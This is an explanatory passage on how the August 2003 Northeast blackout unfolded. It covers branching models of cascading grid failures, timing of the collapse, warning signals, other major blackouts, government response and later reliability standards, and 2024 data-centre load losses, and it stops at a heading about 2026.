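With λ = 0.5, the first failure causes half a failure on average, that half causes a quarter, and so on, for an average total of 2 failures. With λ = 0.9, the average total is 10. The last column below assumes, as Dobson and colleagues do, that the number of further failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events.

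| λ | Expected total failures per initial failure | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

The total rises steeply as λ approaches 1. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a failure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. But the chance that nothing follows the first failure is about four in ten at both 0.9 and 0.95, so an operator can't use that rate to tell which value the grid is at.

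Large cascades also become much less rare as λ approaches 1. A cascade of exactly 100 failures is about a billion times less likely than one of 10 when λ = 0.5, about 50 times less likely when λ = 0.9, and about 30 times less likely when λ = 1.

When λ is above 1, the expected number of failures grows from stage to stage until something outside the model stops it, such as load shedding or the grid breaking into islands. A cascade can still die out early by chance. Dobson and Carreras (2005), in *Risk analysis of critical loading and blackouts with cascading events*, calculated that a cascade with one initial failure has about a 20% chance of dying out early when λ is 2, and an 82% chance when λ is 1.1.

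### What λ looks like on a real grid

Most line failures don't cause others. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) analyses 8,864 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. It counts an outage as the start of a new cascade if more than an hour has passed since the previous outage, and as the start of a new stage in the same cascade if more than a minute has passed. This gives 5,227 cascades, with an average λ of 0.29. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) puts the average at 0.28, using similar data.

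The average hides a steep rise within each cascade:

| From stage | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | Later stages (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

On these figures, an outage at the start of a cascade leads to about 0.4 further outages in all, compared with about 3 for an outage in the fourth stage or later. The grid seems to become more fragile as a cascade goes on, which would help explain why a slow failure can turn into a fast one.

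Storms could also explain the rise. Dobson and Carreras grouped outages by time alone, so a storm that knocks out one line after another counts as a single long cascade. Suppose nine in ten initial outages happen on quiet days, with λ fixed at 0.1, and one in ten happens in a storm, with λ fixed at 0.8. Quiet-day cascades soon end, so most of the outages in the later stages come from storms. The average λ then rises from 0.17 to 0.43, 0.71 and 0.79, close to the utility's figures, even though no single cascade has become more dangerous.

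A simulation without weather suggests that some of the rise is real. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) uses a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak, with 2,896 lines and transformers, made secure under the N-1 rule. The simulation removed every possible pair of those parts, 4,191,960 in all, and only 3,170 pairs, or about one in 1,300, caused any further outage. Once a cascade had started, though, further outages were much more likely. The paper attributes this to the N-1 rule, which makes a grid robust against the first loss but does not guarantee that it can withstand later ones. That fits northern Ohio, which stopped being secure as soon as it lost the Harding-Chamberlin line.

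The branching model counts failures but, according to *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014), does not directly represent the physics of how outages spread. Operators therefore cannot use it to predict which line will fail next. It would also treat the three tree contacts on 14 August as parent, child and grandchild, although all three had a common cause, neglected tree clearance.

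### How long each step takes

The branching process in its simplest form has stages but no clock. Dobson and Carreras add one by assuming a fixed time *b* between stages. The number of failures then grows exponentially, at the rate:

μ = ln(λ) / b

If λ is 1.5, the number of failures doubles every 1.7 steps. With ten-minute steps it doubles in 17 minutes, and with ten-second steps in 17 seconds. Shorter steps can therefore make a growing cascade too fast for control room operators to stop, even if λ stays the same. They can't make a shrinking cascade grow, because ln(λ) is negative whenever λ is below 1.

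Dobson and Carreras, working with the physicist David Newman, looked for exponential growth in the records of three blackouts. They counted the line trips that came after an initial disturbance, and for 2003 they included transformers:

| Blackout | Growth in trips per minute | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Western North America, July 1996 | 1.6-fold | 1.5 minutes |
| Western North America, August 1996 | 4-fold | 30 seconds |
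| Northeast, August 2003, first part of the cascade | 1.4-fold | 2 minutes |
| Northeast, August 2003, second part | 18-fold | 14 seconds |

The 2003 figures are rough because the underlying data were not yet available and the researchers had to trace the curve by hand from a graph in the official report. They place the fast part between about 16:08:30 and 16:09:30, at least a minute before the burst of failures in the official timeline. They say a single exponential might fit the 2003 data as well as two do. Still, the official timeline clearly shows that the cascade sped up sharply.

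That could have happened because λ rose or because the steps became shorter, and the growth rate alone does not show which. If λ stayed at 1.5, the two 2003 growth rates would correspond to steps of 72 seconds and 8 seconds. If the steps stayed at 72 seconds, λ would have had to jump from 1.5 to about 32. Shorter steps are far more plausible, and they match what investigators know about the equipment.

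As the blackout progressed, lines dropped out and pushed their load onto others faster. During the slow phase, an overloaded line took minutes to heat and sag (23 minutes for Dale-West Canton). From 16:05:57, relays disconnected lines within seconds, and once the power swings began, some did so in a fraction of a second.

Few simulations include these different timescales. *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) describes one that does. In its model, a line-temperature relay takes about 60 seconds to trip after a large jump in load, while a relay that detects apparent short circuits takes half a second. In one run on a small test grid, a line failed at 10 seconds. The short-circuit relay on another line tripped half a second later and split the grid in two. Voltage at one location had fallen below the load-shedding threshold at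 about 10.2 seconds, but the load-shedding relay also had a half-second delay, so it disconnected customers at 10.7 seconds, after the split.

Song and colleagues also compared their model with a simpler one that leaves out swings and voltage collapse. The results were mostly similar for the early stages of a cascade but differed substantially for the later ones. An operator who relies on the simpler kind of model may therefore predict the slow phase well but be wrong about what follows.

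### What the gaps between failures showed

If step times shrink before a collapse, an operator might hope to see the collapse coming in the times between failures. The main 345-kV failures on 14 August came at these intervals:

| Line | Time | Gap since the previous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | – |
| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32:03 | 26 min 22 s |
| Star-South Canton | 15:41:35 | 9 min 32 s |
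| Sammis-Star | 16:05:57 | 24 min 22 s |
| Muskingum-Ohio Central-Galion | 16:08:59 | 3 min 2 s |
| East Lima-Fostoria Central | 16:09:06 | 7 s |
| Argenta-Battle Creek | 16:10:36.2 | 1 min 30 s |
| Two more lines in Michigan | By 16:10:36.8 | Under 1 s |

The second gap was much shorter than the first, but the third was almost as long as the first, so someone watching only these lines at 16:05 might have thought the situation was calming down.

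A rough test puts the first clear statistical sign of acceleration at 16:09:06, when the large power swings began, more than three minutes after Sammis-Star tripped. The first three gaps between line failures average about 20 minutes. If lines had kept failing at random at that rate, a gap of three minutes or less would have occurred about 14% of the time (1 − e^(−3/20)), so the failure at 16:08:59 was not strong evidence of a change. The next failure came seven seconds later, and a gap of seven seconds or less would have occurred about 0.6% of the time.

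Counting the weaker 138-kV lines as well gives an earlier but misleading signal. Twelve of them failed in the 20 minutes to 15:59:00. A lull of almost seven minutes then looked like a recovery, but it ended only two seconds before the cascade. By then, Sammis-Star was well above its emergency rating. The load on the lines still in service was a better guide to the danger than the rate at which other lines had been failing.

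### The latent period in simulations

Simulated cascades often begin slowly too. In *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies*, Spiewak, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) modelled the grid of the western United States with 13,135 connection points and 17,544 lines. They set each line's capacity to its starting load multiplied by a tolerance, α, with a minimum capacity for lightly loaded lines. In each run they removed one line, chosen at random from a band of lines with similar loads, and recalculated the flows. They then removed all overloaded lines at once and recalculated, repeating this until no line was overloaded. They did 100 runs for each setting.

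The model grid almost always ended up meeting either more than 90% of its original demand or less than 80%. It always ended up below 80% when the first line to fail was among the most heavily loaded tenth and the tolerance α was below 1.3. Large blackouts could still occur at an α of 1.9, but they were very unlikely at 2 and above.

In the runs that ended in a large blackout, the demand served barely fell at first. Spiewak and colleagues call this the latent period and measure it as the number of steps before the grid meets less than 95% of its original demand. During this period, few lines failed and the damage stayed close to the first failure. The demand served then dropped quickly across the whole grid. The latent period grew in proportion to the tolerance, and with high tolerances a large cascade could last around 40 steps. Cascades that stayed small usually ended in fewer than eight.

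The paper concludes that operators could stop most blackouts by acting during the latent period. Its results only partly support this, because a step in the model is one round of recalculation, not a fixed length of time. Ten steps of heating and sagging could take hours, while ten steps of relay action could take a few seconds. We therefore can't tell from a latent period of ten steps whether a person would have time to act.

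In the 2003 blackout, for example, the grid was still well inside its latent period by the 95% yardstick when Sammis-Star tripped, because so few customers had lost power. But FirstEnergy's operators had already run out of time.

The model is also little help in recognising a latent period while it is happening. The area without power grew slowly in the early steps whether or not a run ended in a large blackout. Small cascades are usually over by the eighth step, so one that continues past it is more likely to become large, but an operator who waits that long uses up much of the time available.

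Some of the sharpness of the collapse may come from how the simulation removes overloaded parts. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a review of such models, report that the two-group pattern appears when a simulation removes all the overloaded parts at once. When it removes only one overloaded line at a time, blackouts of every size occur, with larger ones steadily rarer. On 14 August, the cascade looked more like one-at-a-time removal during its slow phase and more like simultaneous removal at the end. Valdez and colleagues also describe a slow plateau before collapse in models of linked networks, and they warn that all these models show possible mechanisms rather than precisely predict how a particular system will behave.

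Spiewak and colleagues' grid did not satisfy the N-1 rule either. They argue that removing one line from it is equivalent to removing two from a grid that does. In the Polish simulation, about one pair of lines in 1,300 caused any further outage, which suggests that even double failures are rarely so dangerous. However, that simulation tested all pairs, not just the most heavily loaded lines.

### Signals that might give earlier warning

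The phase angle between two places measures how far the alternating voltage at one runs ahead of the voltage at the other. It widens when power has to travel by a weaker route, so it reflects the strain on the whole path, not just one line. Reconstructions from the investigation's data show the angle between Cleveland and western Michigan widening for about an hour before the cascade, as one line after another failed, and then much faster in the last minutes. Operators could not watch this as it happened, because measuring the angle between distant places requires instruments with precisely synchronised clocks, and few were in service in the region in 2003.

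The formula for power swings, F = K × sin(θ₂ − θ₁), shows why the angle gives its clearest signal late. Take a connection that has to deliver 600 MW while line failures reduce *K*, the most it can carry:

| K | Angle needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 37° |
| 900 MW | 42° |
| 800 MW | 49° |
| 700 MW | 59° |
| 610 MW | 80° |

Losing the first 100 MW of capacity widens the angle by 5°, and losing the last 90 MW widens it by 21°. An alarm with a low threshold would have given more warning on 14 August, but it would also have gone off on ordinary days with heavy power transfers. An operator would need a long record of normal angles to choose a sensible setting.

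A second signal is critical slowing down, the tendency of many systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach instability. In the simplest model, a disturbance shrinks at a rate *k* while random noise, such as customers switching appliances on and off, keeps creating new ones. The variance of the measurements is then proportional to 1/k. The correlation between two readings taken a time *t* apart, called the autocorrelation, is e^(−kt). If *k* falls from 1 to 0.25 per second, the variance becomes four times as large and the autocorrelation over one second rises from 0.37 to 0.78. A computer can look for both changes in ordinary measurements without a model of the grid.

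In 2012, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez, Paul Hines and Christopher Danforth applied this idea to recordings from the western blackout of 10 August 1996 and reported signs of slowing down before the grid broke apart. Later work by Hines and others found that the signal depends on what the instruments measure and where, and that measurement noise can hide it.

Critical slowing down would have been less useful against the failures in Ohio. It signals that a grid is gradually approaching instability, but a tree contact or a relay trip can make a grid unstable suddenly. After Sammis-Star failed, the oscillation at Niagara Falls quickly died away, as it does on a stable grid, so a detector there might well have shown nothing wrong as the cascade began. Low voltage and overloaded lines were stronger evidence of danger that afternoon, and ordinary instruments were already measuring both.

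False alarms are a problem for any such detector because dangerous hours are so rare. Suppose that one hour in 10,000 leads towards a large blackout, which is a little less than one such hour a year, and that a detector catches 95% of those hours and goes off wrongly in only 1% of the others. In 10,000 hours it would give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so roughly 1% of its alarms would be genuine. That is below the 2.4% risk at which cutting off 1,500 MW would have been worthwhile in the earlier calculation, so an alarm alone would not justify disconnecting customers. It would be more than enough to justify an easy response, such as checking that the alarm system works or phoning a neighbouring grid operator.

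### Five other blackouts

Official investigations of other large blackouts allow a rough comparison. In the table, warning time runs from the first event that a well-equipped control room could have recognised as serious, and collapse time is the length of the fast failure at the end. Deciding when each period began takes some judgement.

| Blackout | Warning time | Collapse time |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast, 14 August 2003 | About 1 hour after the first 345-kV failure | About 7 minutes |
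| Northeast, 9 November 1965 | None that operators recognised | Seconds for the grid to break up; about 12 minutes until New York City went dark |
| Western North America, 10 August 1996 | About 100 minutes after the first major tree contact | Just over 1 minute until the grid broke up |
| Italy, 28 September 2003 | About 24 minutes | About 12 seconds to separate from its neighbours, then 2.5 minutes to a blackout |
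| US Southwest, 8 September 2011 | About 11 minutes, most of it with failures already spreading | Under 1 minute |
| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | About 30 minutes after the first strong oscillation | Under 30 seconds |

The western blackout of August 1996 is the closest match to 14 August 2003. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, lost one 500-kV line to a tree shortly after 14:00 and another before 15:00. The loss of a third at about 15:42 overloaded other lines, and a fourth line hit a tree five minutes later. Generators at a large hydroelectric plant then began to trip. Power swings grew instead of dying away, and broke the western grid into islands in little more than a minute. As in Ohio, the failure progressed slowly while lines sagged into trees, then quickly once relays and power swings were driving it.

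Operators had less time in Italy, and they used some of it to respond. A line bringing power through Switzerland hit a tree at 03:01. About ten minutes later, the Swiss operator telephoned its Italian counterpart and asked it to reduce imports by 300 MW, which it did within another ten minutes. The reduction was not enough, and a second overloaded Swiss line hit a tree at 03:25. The remaining connections failed within seconds, and Italy lost imports that had been supplying about a quarter of its demand. The second line could carry its overload for only about 15 minutes, so making the first call after ten minutes left very little room for error.

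The 2011 Southwest blackout had no long slow phase. A 500-kV line in Arizona tripped at about 15:27 after a technician made a switching mistake. Within 40 seconds, relays had disconnected two overloaded transformers in southern California, and San Diego was dark 11 minutes after the first trip. The federal energy regulator and NERC found that operators had not been keeping the system secure against the loss of that one line. The danger existed before 15:27, but someone would have had to calculate it, because there was no event to see. An operator with a ten-minute load-shedding plan would have had to decide to use it almost immediately after the line tripped.

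The 1965 blackout gave the least warning. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, a backup relay disconnected one of five lines carrying power from a plant near Niagara Falls towards Toronto, because the load had exceeded the relay's 375 MW setting, which operators did not know about. The other four lines tripped within 2.5 seconds, and the power that had been going to Toronto surged into New York State. The sequence was partly the reverse of 2003, because the grid broke up in seconds but New York City's system then kept running for about 12 minutes with too little generation. An operator there still had some time to cut load.

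The blackout in Spain and Portugal fits the pattern least well. The expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a factual account in October 2025 that describes two periods of strong oscillation, beginning at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators noticed both and acted, for example by reducing exports to France and bringing more lines into service. These steps damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, since lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. From about 12:32 the voltage climbed quickly. Power plants disconnected because the voltage was too high, which removed equipment that had been holding it down, so it rose further. The first large loss came at 12:32:57, and both countries' grids had collapsed by 12:33:24.

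Spain's operators therefore had half an hour of warning and a working alarm system, and they responded, but the grid still failed in 27 seconds. The warning was about oscillations, but high voltage caused the collapse. Under-voltage load shedding, the automatic remedy that might have helped Cleveland, would have done nothing here, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further. A fast automatic safeguard works only if its designers anticipated the kind of failure that occurs.

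Operators had an hour or more of warning only in the 1996 and 2003 blackouts, the two that began with a series of tree contacts. They had between 20 and 30 minutes in Italy and Iberia, at most 11 minutes in the Southwest, and none in 1965 before the grid broke up. In all six blackouts, though, the grid broke up faster than a control room could have responded by telephone.

### What famous blackouts leave out

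These blackouts are well known because they became large, so looking only at them makes collapse seem a more common outcome than it is. In the utility records behind *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data*, 26% of cascades involved more than one line outage, 6.6% involved more than three, and 0.7% reached ten or more. Cascades that stop early get no official inquiry. Some of them probably had a long slow phase that an operator noticed and ended, and those cases would show how useful a warning can be.

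The sample may also exaggerate how sudden collapses are. People have time to contain a failure that spreads over several hours, so it is less likely to become famous. Even if the five other blackouts were a random sample, the fact that all five ended fast would be compatible with as many as 45% of large blackouts ending slowly (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Warning signs also look clearer in hindsight. Investigators working backwards from a blackout can nearly always find a first event, but similar events can pass without consequences, as the tree contact in southern Ohio did at 14:02 on 14 August. To learn how useful a tree contact or an oscillation is as a warning to operators, researchers would need to count every day on which one occurred, including the uneventful days.

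Chance matters even after a cascade has started to grow. By Dobson and Carreras's figures, a single failure on a grid where λ is 1.1 dies out about four times in five. An operator who had seen several die out would have good reason to expect the next one to do the same.

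## What governments did, from the first hour to binding rules

### What Ontario and New York knew

The grids in Ontario and New York had no slow phase of their own and were running normally until shortly after 16:00 on 14 August. New York had about 3,000 MW of spare generation. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid, had received no notification or advisory from any other control area, according to its *Blackout August 14, 2003 Final Report* (2005). The first large power swing, of about 700 MW, came at 16:09:06, and New York lost its last major line to New Jersey 99 seconds later.

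Dave Goulding, who headed Ontario's grid operator, said at a news conference on 29 August that nobody had told his staff about conditions elsewhere that would lead them to expect such a disturbance. His colleague Kim Warren called the 700 MW surge unusual but manageable, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Ontario not to blame for blackout, official says* (2003). Operators at Ontario's nuclear plants had no warning either.

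Ontario's premier, Ernie Eves, complained that American grid managers had failed to notify their Canadian counterparts, as protocols written after the 1965 blackout required. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's findings support him on the lack of notice. It found that FirstEnergy violated NERC's rules by not telling other systems about an impending emergency, and that MISO violated them by not alerting other reliability coordinators. But operators can report an emergency only if they know there is one, and FirstEnergy's operators did not know for most of the last hour.

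The news from Ohio reached PJM, New York's neighbour. PJM's vice president of operations, Michael Kormos, said that AEP first called at about 15:30 (the official timeline has 15:35) and reported another lost line at about 15:45. In principle, PJM had roughly half an hour to tell New York that something was wrong. It spent that time trying to find out whether the problem was real, because it received such calls daily, some of them based on faulty data, and its own grid looked normal. After that, "things were happening too rapidly to even have conversations," Kormos said in the Southeast Missourian's *Blackout warnings came too late, power grid operator says*.

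An earlier call to New York or Toronto might have made the blackout smaller but probably wouldn't have prevented it. Eastern New York was nearly 7,000 MW short of generation after it separated, more than twice the whole state's surplus that afternoon. Ontario was importing about 2,300 MW, almost a tenth of its demand, and could have reduced its exposure by starting more of its own plants. But neither New York nor Ontario could have relieved the overloaded lines around Cleveland, because that required load shedding in Ohio.

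### The first evening's explanations

Within hours, officials began naming causes, most of them in the other country. A spokesman for Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, said that lightning had struck a power plant on the American side of the Niagara region. Chrétien's office later changed this to a fire at the plant. The defence minister, John McCallum, instead told reporters that "The fire started at a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania", as quoted in the Southeast Missourian's *Canada blames outage on fire, lightning*. He later appeared to weaken this claim to an "outage" at the plant.

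None of this was true. Pennsylvania's emergency agency had a direct line to each of the state's five nuclear plants and said all were running at full power. The New York Power Authority said its Niagara plant had never stopped and had not been hit by lightning. A reporter who went there found the lights on, according to CBS News' *U.S., Canada Play Blame Game*.

American officials were also wrong about where the blackout started. The office of New York's governor, George Pataki, suspected a transmission problem from Canada. PBS NewsHour's *Electricity Blackout Hits Major U.S., Canadian Cities* (2003) reported that by 18:32 New York City's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, had told a press conference that a failure in northern New York or southern Canada had spread as far west as Ohio. The failure had actually spread the other way, from Ohio. New York's operators had just seen thousands of megawatts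 surge out of the state towards Ontario, which may be why officials there suspected a cause to the north.

In a news release that night, NYISO (2003) came closer, placing the fault "west of the Ontario power system" at about 16:11. The direction was right, but 16:11 was the time of the collapse, five minutes after the cascade began and more than an hour after the first 345-kV line failed in Ohio. By the end of August, investigators were concentrating on FirstEnergy's lines.

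Denials were more reliable than accusations that evening. An official at Ontario's power company was right to say that the trigger had not been on its system, as the Niagara and Pennsylvania officials had been. Each could check their own equipment in minutes, but finding where the failure had started took weeks because it meant combining many companies' records. Even then, a simplified version circulated. CBC News' *Power Outage* (2003), updated on the day of the interim report in November, wrongly reported that the investigators believed the shutdown of the Eastlake plant had triggered the blackout.

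### How investigators ruled out an attack

The blackout came less than two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so officials had to address the possibility of terrorism immediately. By 18:32 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between American states, had said it had no indication of terrorism. Bloomberg said he was "100 percent sure" that there was no evidence of it "as of this moment". President George W. Bush went further and ruled terrorism out that day, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Huge power blackout hits U.S., Canada*. Bloomberg's wording was safer, because nobody yet knew what had caused the blackout.

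There were reasons to investigate whether the blackout was an attack. In January, an internet worm called Slammer had disabled monitoring computers at FirstEnergy's idle Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In late July, the two governments had warned the energy industry that al-Qaeda might attack power plants or oil facilities on the American east coast that summer. On 18 August, the newspaper Al-Hayat published a statement attributed to al-Qaeda, claiming that its "brigades" had hit two power plants on Osama bin Laden's orders.

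Larry Mefford, who led counterterrorism at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), told Congress on 4 September that the FBI had found no evidence of terrorism or other crime. He called the claim of responsibility "no more than wishful thinking". The security group of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reached the same conclusion in November and confirmed it in April 2004. It found no sign of explosions or sabotage, and the damage on the lines had natural causes.

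Investigators found the trees that the lines had touched, which is very strong evidence against a physical attack. The evidence against a computer attack is less direct. The security group relied on interviews, telephone transcripts and intelligence, and decided that it did not need to examine logs from routers, firewalls or the control-room software. An attack on FirstEnergy's alarms is improbable mainly because GE later reproduced their failure, which came from an ordinary programming error.

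### Restoring the power

Ontario's demand fell from 24,099 MW at 16:10 to 2,574 MW at 16:17. Its grid operator, now called the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), took up to 30 hours to rebuild the grid. Restoration in New York took just under 30 hours. Bloomberg had hoped for power "before dark" on the first evening, but Consolidated Edison did not finish reconnecting its 3.1 million customers until 21:03 the next day.

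Restoration is slow because many power plants need electricity from the grid before they can start. Operators must start with plants that are still running or can start by themselves, use them to power nearby lines and other plants, and add customers gradually so that supply and demand stay balanced. In Ontario they started with hydroelectric stations at Niagara Falls and Cornwall, which had kept running. They restored power to generators first, then to the remaining high-voltage lines and critical users, and then to the local companies that supply homes, according to IESO's *Looking Back at Blackout 2003*.

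During the collapse, operators in western New York shut down some generators by hand as the units became thermally unstable. NYISO says this allowed the generators to restart quickly.

Ontario remained short of power after its grid was repaired because of its nuclear plants. Eleven reactors had been running at high power. Four disconnected from the grid but kept running at reduced power, ready to reconnect when the grid operator asked. The other seven shut down. In a reactor of the Canadian design, substances that absorb neutrons build up in the fuel after a shutdown. Unless operators restart the reactor quickly, they must wait about two days for those substances to decay. If they find a problem and put the reactor into a more secure shutdown, the whole process takes about six days, not counting repairs.

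That explains much of why the grid was restored in 30 hours but rolling blackouts lasted more than a week. Ontario's state of emergency lasted until 22 August, and daily appeals to the public helped reduce peak demand by 15 to 20%. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that some reactors, particularly at the Darlington plant, might have returned to service within an hour if procedures had given operators more freedom to use the control rods. Here too the chance to act passed early, and operators who missed it could not restart a reactor for days.

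The blackout also hindered the officials who were supposed to respond to it. Canada's nuclear regulator could not immediately open its emergency centre because its head office had no power, so its staff contacted the plants from elsewhere.

### From a joint inquiry to binding rules

Bush said on the day of the blackout that he would order a review of "why the cascade was so significant", according to The Electricity Forum's *Remembering the blackout of 2003*. By the next day, the review had become a joint inquiry with Canada. Each country named four members, including a co-chair. Officials from both countries worked in the groups that examined the grid, the nuclear plants and security.

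| Date | Step | Time since the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2003 | Bush and Chrétien order a joint Task Force | 1 day |
| 12 September 2003 | The Task Force publishes a timeline of events | 4 weeks |
| 19 November 2003 | It publishes its interim report on the causes | 14 weeks |
| 5 April 2004 | It releases its final report, with 46 recommendations | Almost 8 months |
| 8 August 2005 | The United States enacts a law providing for mandatory standards | Almost 2 years |
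| 18 June 2007 | The first standards become enforceable in the United States | 3 years and 10 months |

The inquiry worked well as diplomacy. The two governments had blamed each other on the first evening, but three months later the American co-chair, energy secretary Spencer Abraham, publicly said the blackout had started in Ohio. He said in *Remarks by Secretary of Energy Spencer Abraham* (2003) that FirstEnergy had violated at least four of NERC's standards and that MISO had violated two. The final report added a seventh violation, the lack of joint procedures between PJM and MISO, and another cause, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system. It otherwise kept the interim conclusions.

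The inquiry could not punish anyone or change the law. It mainly recommended that Congress make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for breaking them. Two bills already contained the necessary provisions, so uncertainty about what to do did not cause the long wait for a law. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let FERC appoint a body to write and enforce standards, subject to FERC's approval. FERC chose NERC in 2006 and approved the first 83 standards in March 2007. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

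IESO says that before the blackout, only Ontario had mandatory standards. That may be too narrow, because NYISO says agreements and contracts also required operators in New York and New England to follow the standards. Ontario had binding rules but still lost power because of failures in a place without them, which is the strongest argument for common rules across an interconnected grid. American law does not apply in Canada, so the provinces had to make the standards binding themselves.

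NERC's role is therefore very different now. In March testimony, Robb (2026) describes NERC as an international regulatory authority that develops and enforces mandatory standards, under FERC's oversight in the United States.

### Rules that buy time

Several of the reforms give operators more time or help them notice trouble sooner. Under a test that NERC adopted in 2004, a relay must not disconnect a line that is carrying 150% of its emergency rating at 85% of normal voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30°. A version of this test became a binding standard in 2010.

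FirstEnergy's emergency rating for Sammis-Star, for example, was about 2,190 amperes (2,850 ÷ 1.30), and 150% of that is about 3,290. Normal voltage to ground on a 345-kV line is about 199 kV, so a relay that met the test could not trip at impedances above about 51 ohms at that angle (0.85 × 199,000 ÷ 3,290). Using the voltage at Star, the line's impedance just before it tripped was about 63 ohms (0.908 × 199,000 ÷ 2,850), so on these figures such a relay would have left it in service. The real margin was smaller, because these relays trip at higher impedances when the current lags further behind the voltage, and the heavy reactive flow on Sammis-Star had increased the lag.

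The standard on trees became enforceable in 2007. It covers lines of 200 kV and above, plus some lower-voltage lines whose loss would be especially serious. Under the current version, a tree that grows too close to a line is a violation even if no outage follows. A rule that only required inspections would have changed little, because FirstEnergy already inspected its lines twice a year. Many 138-kV lines, like the one that hit a tree two seconds before the cascade, can still fall outside the standard.

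In 2004, NERC also called for operators to receive at least five days of emergency training and drills a year, using realistic simulations. Over the following decade, utilities installed more than a thousand of the synchronised instruments that could have shown operators the widening angle between Cleveland and Michigan. The instruments typically take 30 readings a second, but they would not have given anyone time to act in the final nine seconds.

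The most direct response to FirstEnergy's alarm failure is a standard called TOP-010-1(i), which took effect in April 2018, more than 14 years after the blackout. It requires companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand to have a monitor that notifies their operators when the alarm processor fails. The monitor has to be independent enough that the same fault doesn't disable it along with the alarms. A parallel standard covers reliability coordinators.

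Another standard requires operators to tell their reliability coordinator, and any neighbours they know to be affected, about an unplanned loss of monitoring that lasts 30 minutes or more. If FirstEnergy had noticed the failure at 14:14 and followed this rule, MISO would have heard by about 14:44, about 20 minutes before the first 345-kV line failed. Operators must also now assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, which is longer than the gap between the first two 345-kV failures on 14 August.

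Binding rules have not guaranteed compliance. When the 2011 Southwest blackout happened, four years after penalties became available, the grid's operators were not meeting the N-1 rule. The Northeast has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. The one before 2003 was in 1965, and if such blackouts occurred at random once every 38 years on average, the chance of going 23 years without one would be about 55% (e^(−23/38)).

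### Control rooms still lose their tools

Control-room computer failures remain a concern. NERC's *SOR 2025 Technical Assessment* (2025), part of its yearly review of the grid's reliability, has a separate section on loss of situational awareness. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a lesson for the industry on a "SCADA Failover Event", published on 25 June 2026. SCADA is the part of the control-room software that gathers measurements and sends commands. A failover is a switch to backup equipment, which did not help FirstEnergy at 14:41. The announcement does not give the event's length or consequences, and a single case cannot show how common such failures are.

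Counts of these failures also depend on what companies have to report. The mandatory reporting standard covers a complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for at least 30 continuous minutes. FirstEnergy's two servers were down together for 14 minutes and later for 13, so neither outage would have qualified. Its alarms were out for far longer, but its software was still collecting accurate readings, so that failure might not have counted as a complete loss.

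## AI data centres and AI tools as parts of the grid

Some factories around Akron disconnected themselves on 14 August 2003 because their equipment could not tolerate the low voltage. Data centres, which run AI and other computing, now do the same on a much larger scale. Many are close together in northern Virginia, where a fault on one line can cut demand by thousands of megawatts within seconds.

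### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

On 10 July 2024, at about 19:00 EDT, a lightning arrester (a device that protects a line from surges) failed on a 230-kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds. Most short circuits are temporary, so the line had an automatic control that reconnected it to test whether the fault had gone. Each end of the line made three attempts. The two ends made the first attempt together and the later ones about five seconds apart, and each attempt pulled the voltage down again. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives the times:

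| Dip | Time after the first dip | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 42 ms | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 66 ms | Both ends reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 s | 58 ms | One end reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 s | 50 ms | The other end reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 s | 66 ms | One end reconnects |
| 6 | 81.7 s | 59 ms | The other end reconnects |

The voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the dips. A data centre's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the servers to batteries during a dip. Most battery systems switch back once the voltage recovers, but systems that use a flywheel and a diesel engine usually stay off the grid until someone reconnects them by hand.

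Some data centres also had control logic that counted the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, it moved the site to backup power until staff reconnected it to the grid (NERC, 2025).

The third dip came less than 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Demand fell by about 1,500 MW in total, all of it from data centres, and utility equipment disconnected none of it. With less power flowing, the voltage rose to 107% of normal and the frequency to 60.047 hertz. Operators switched off capacitor banks to lower the voltage, and the frequency settled in about four minutes.

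None of this endangered the grid that evening. NERC was more concerned about larger losses in future, and about a large block of demand coming back all at once.

The timings suggest that setting the data centres to disconnect after four dips instead of three would have kept them connected for only another five seconds or so. If the line's control had made its second and third attempts 45 seconds later, no three dips would have fallen within the same minute. But the margin would have been less than half a second, and not every data centre uses the typical settings.

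### A second wave in 2026

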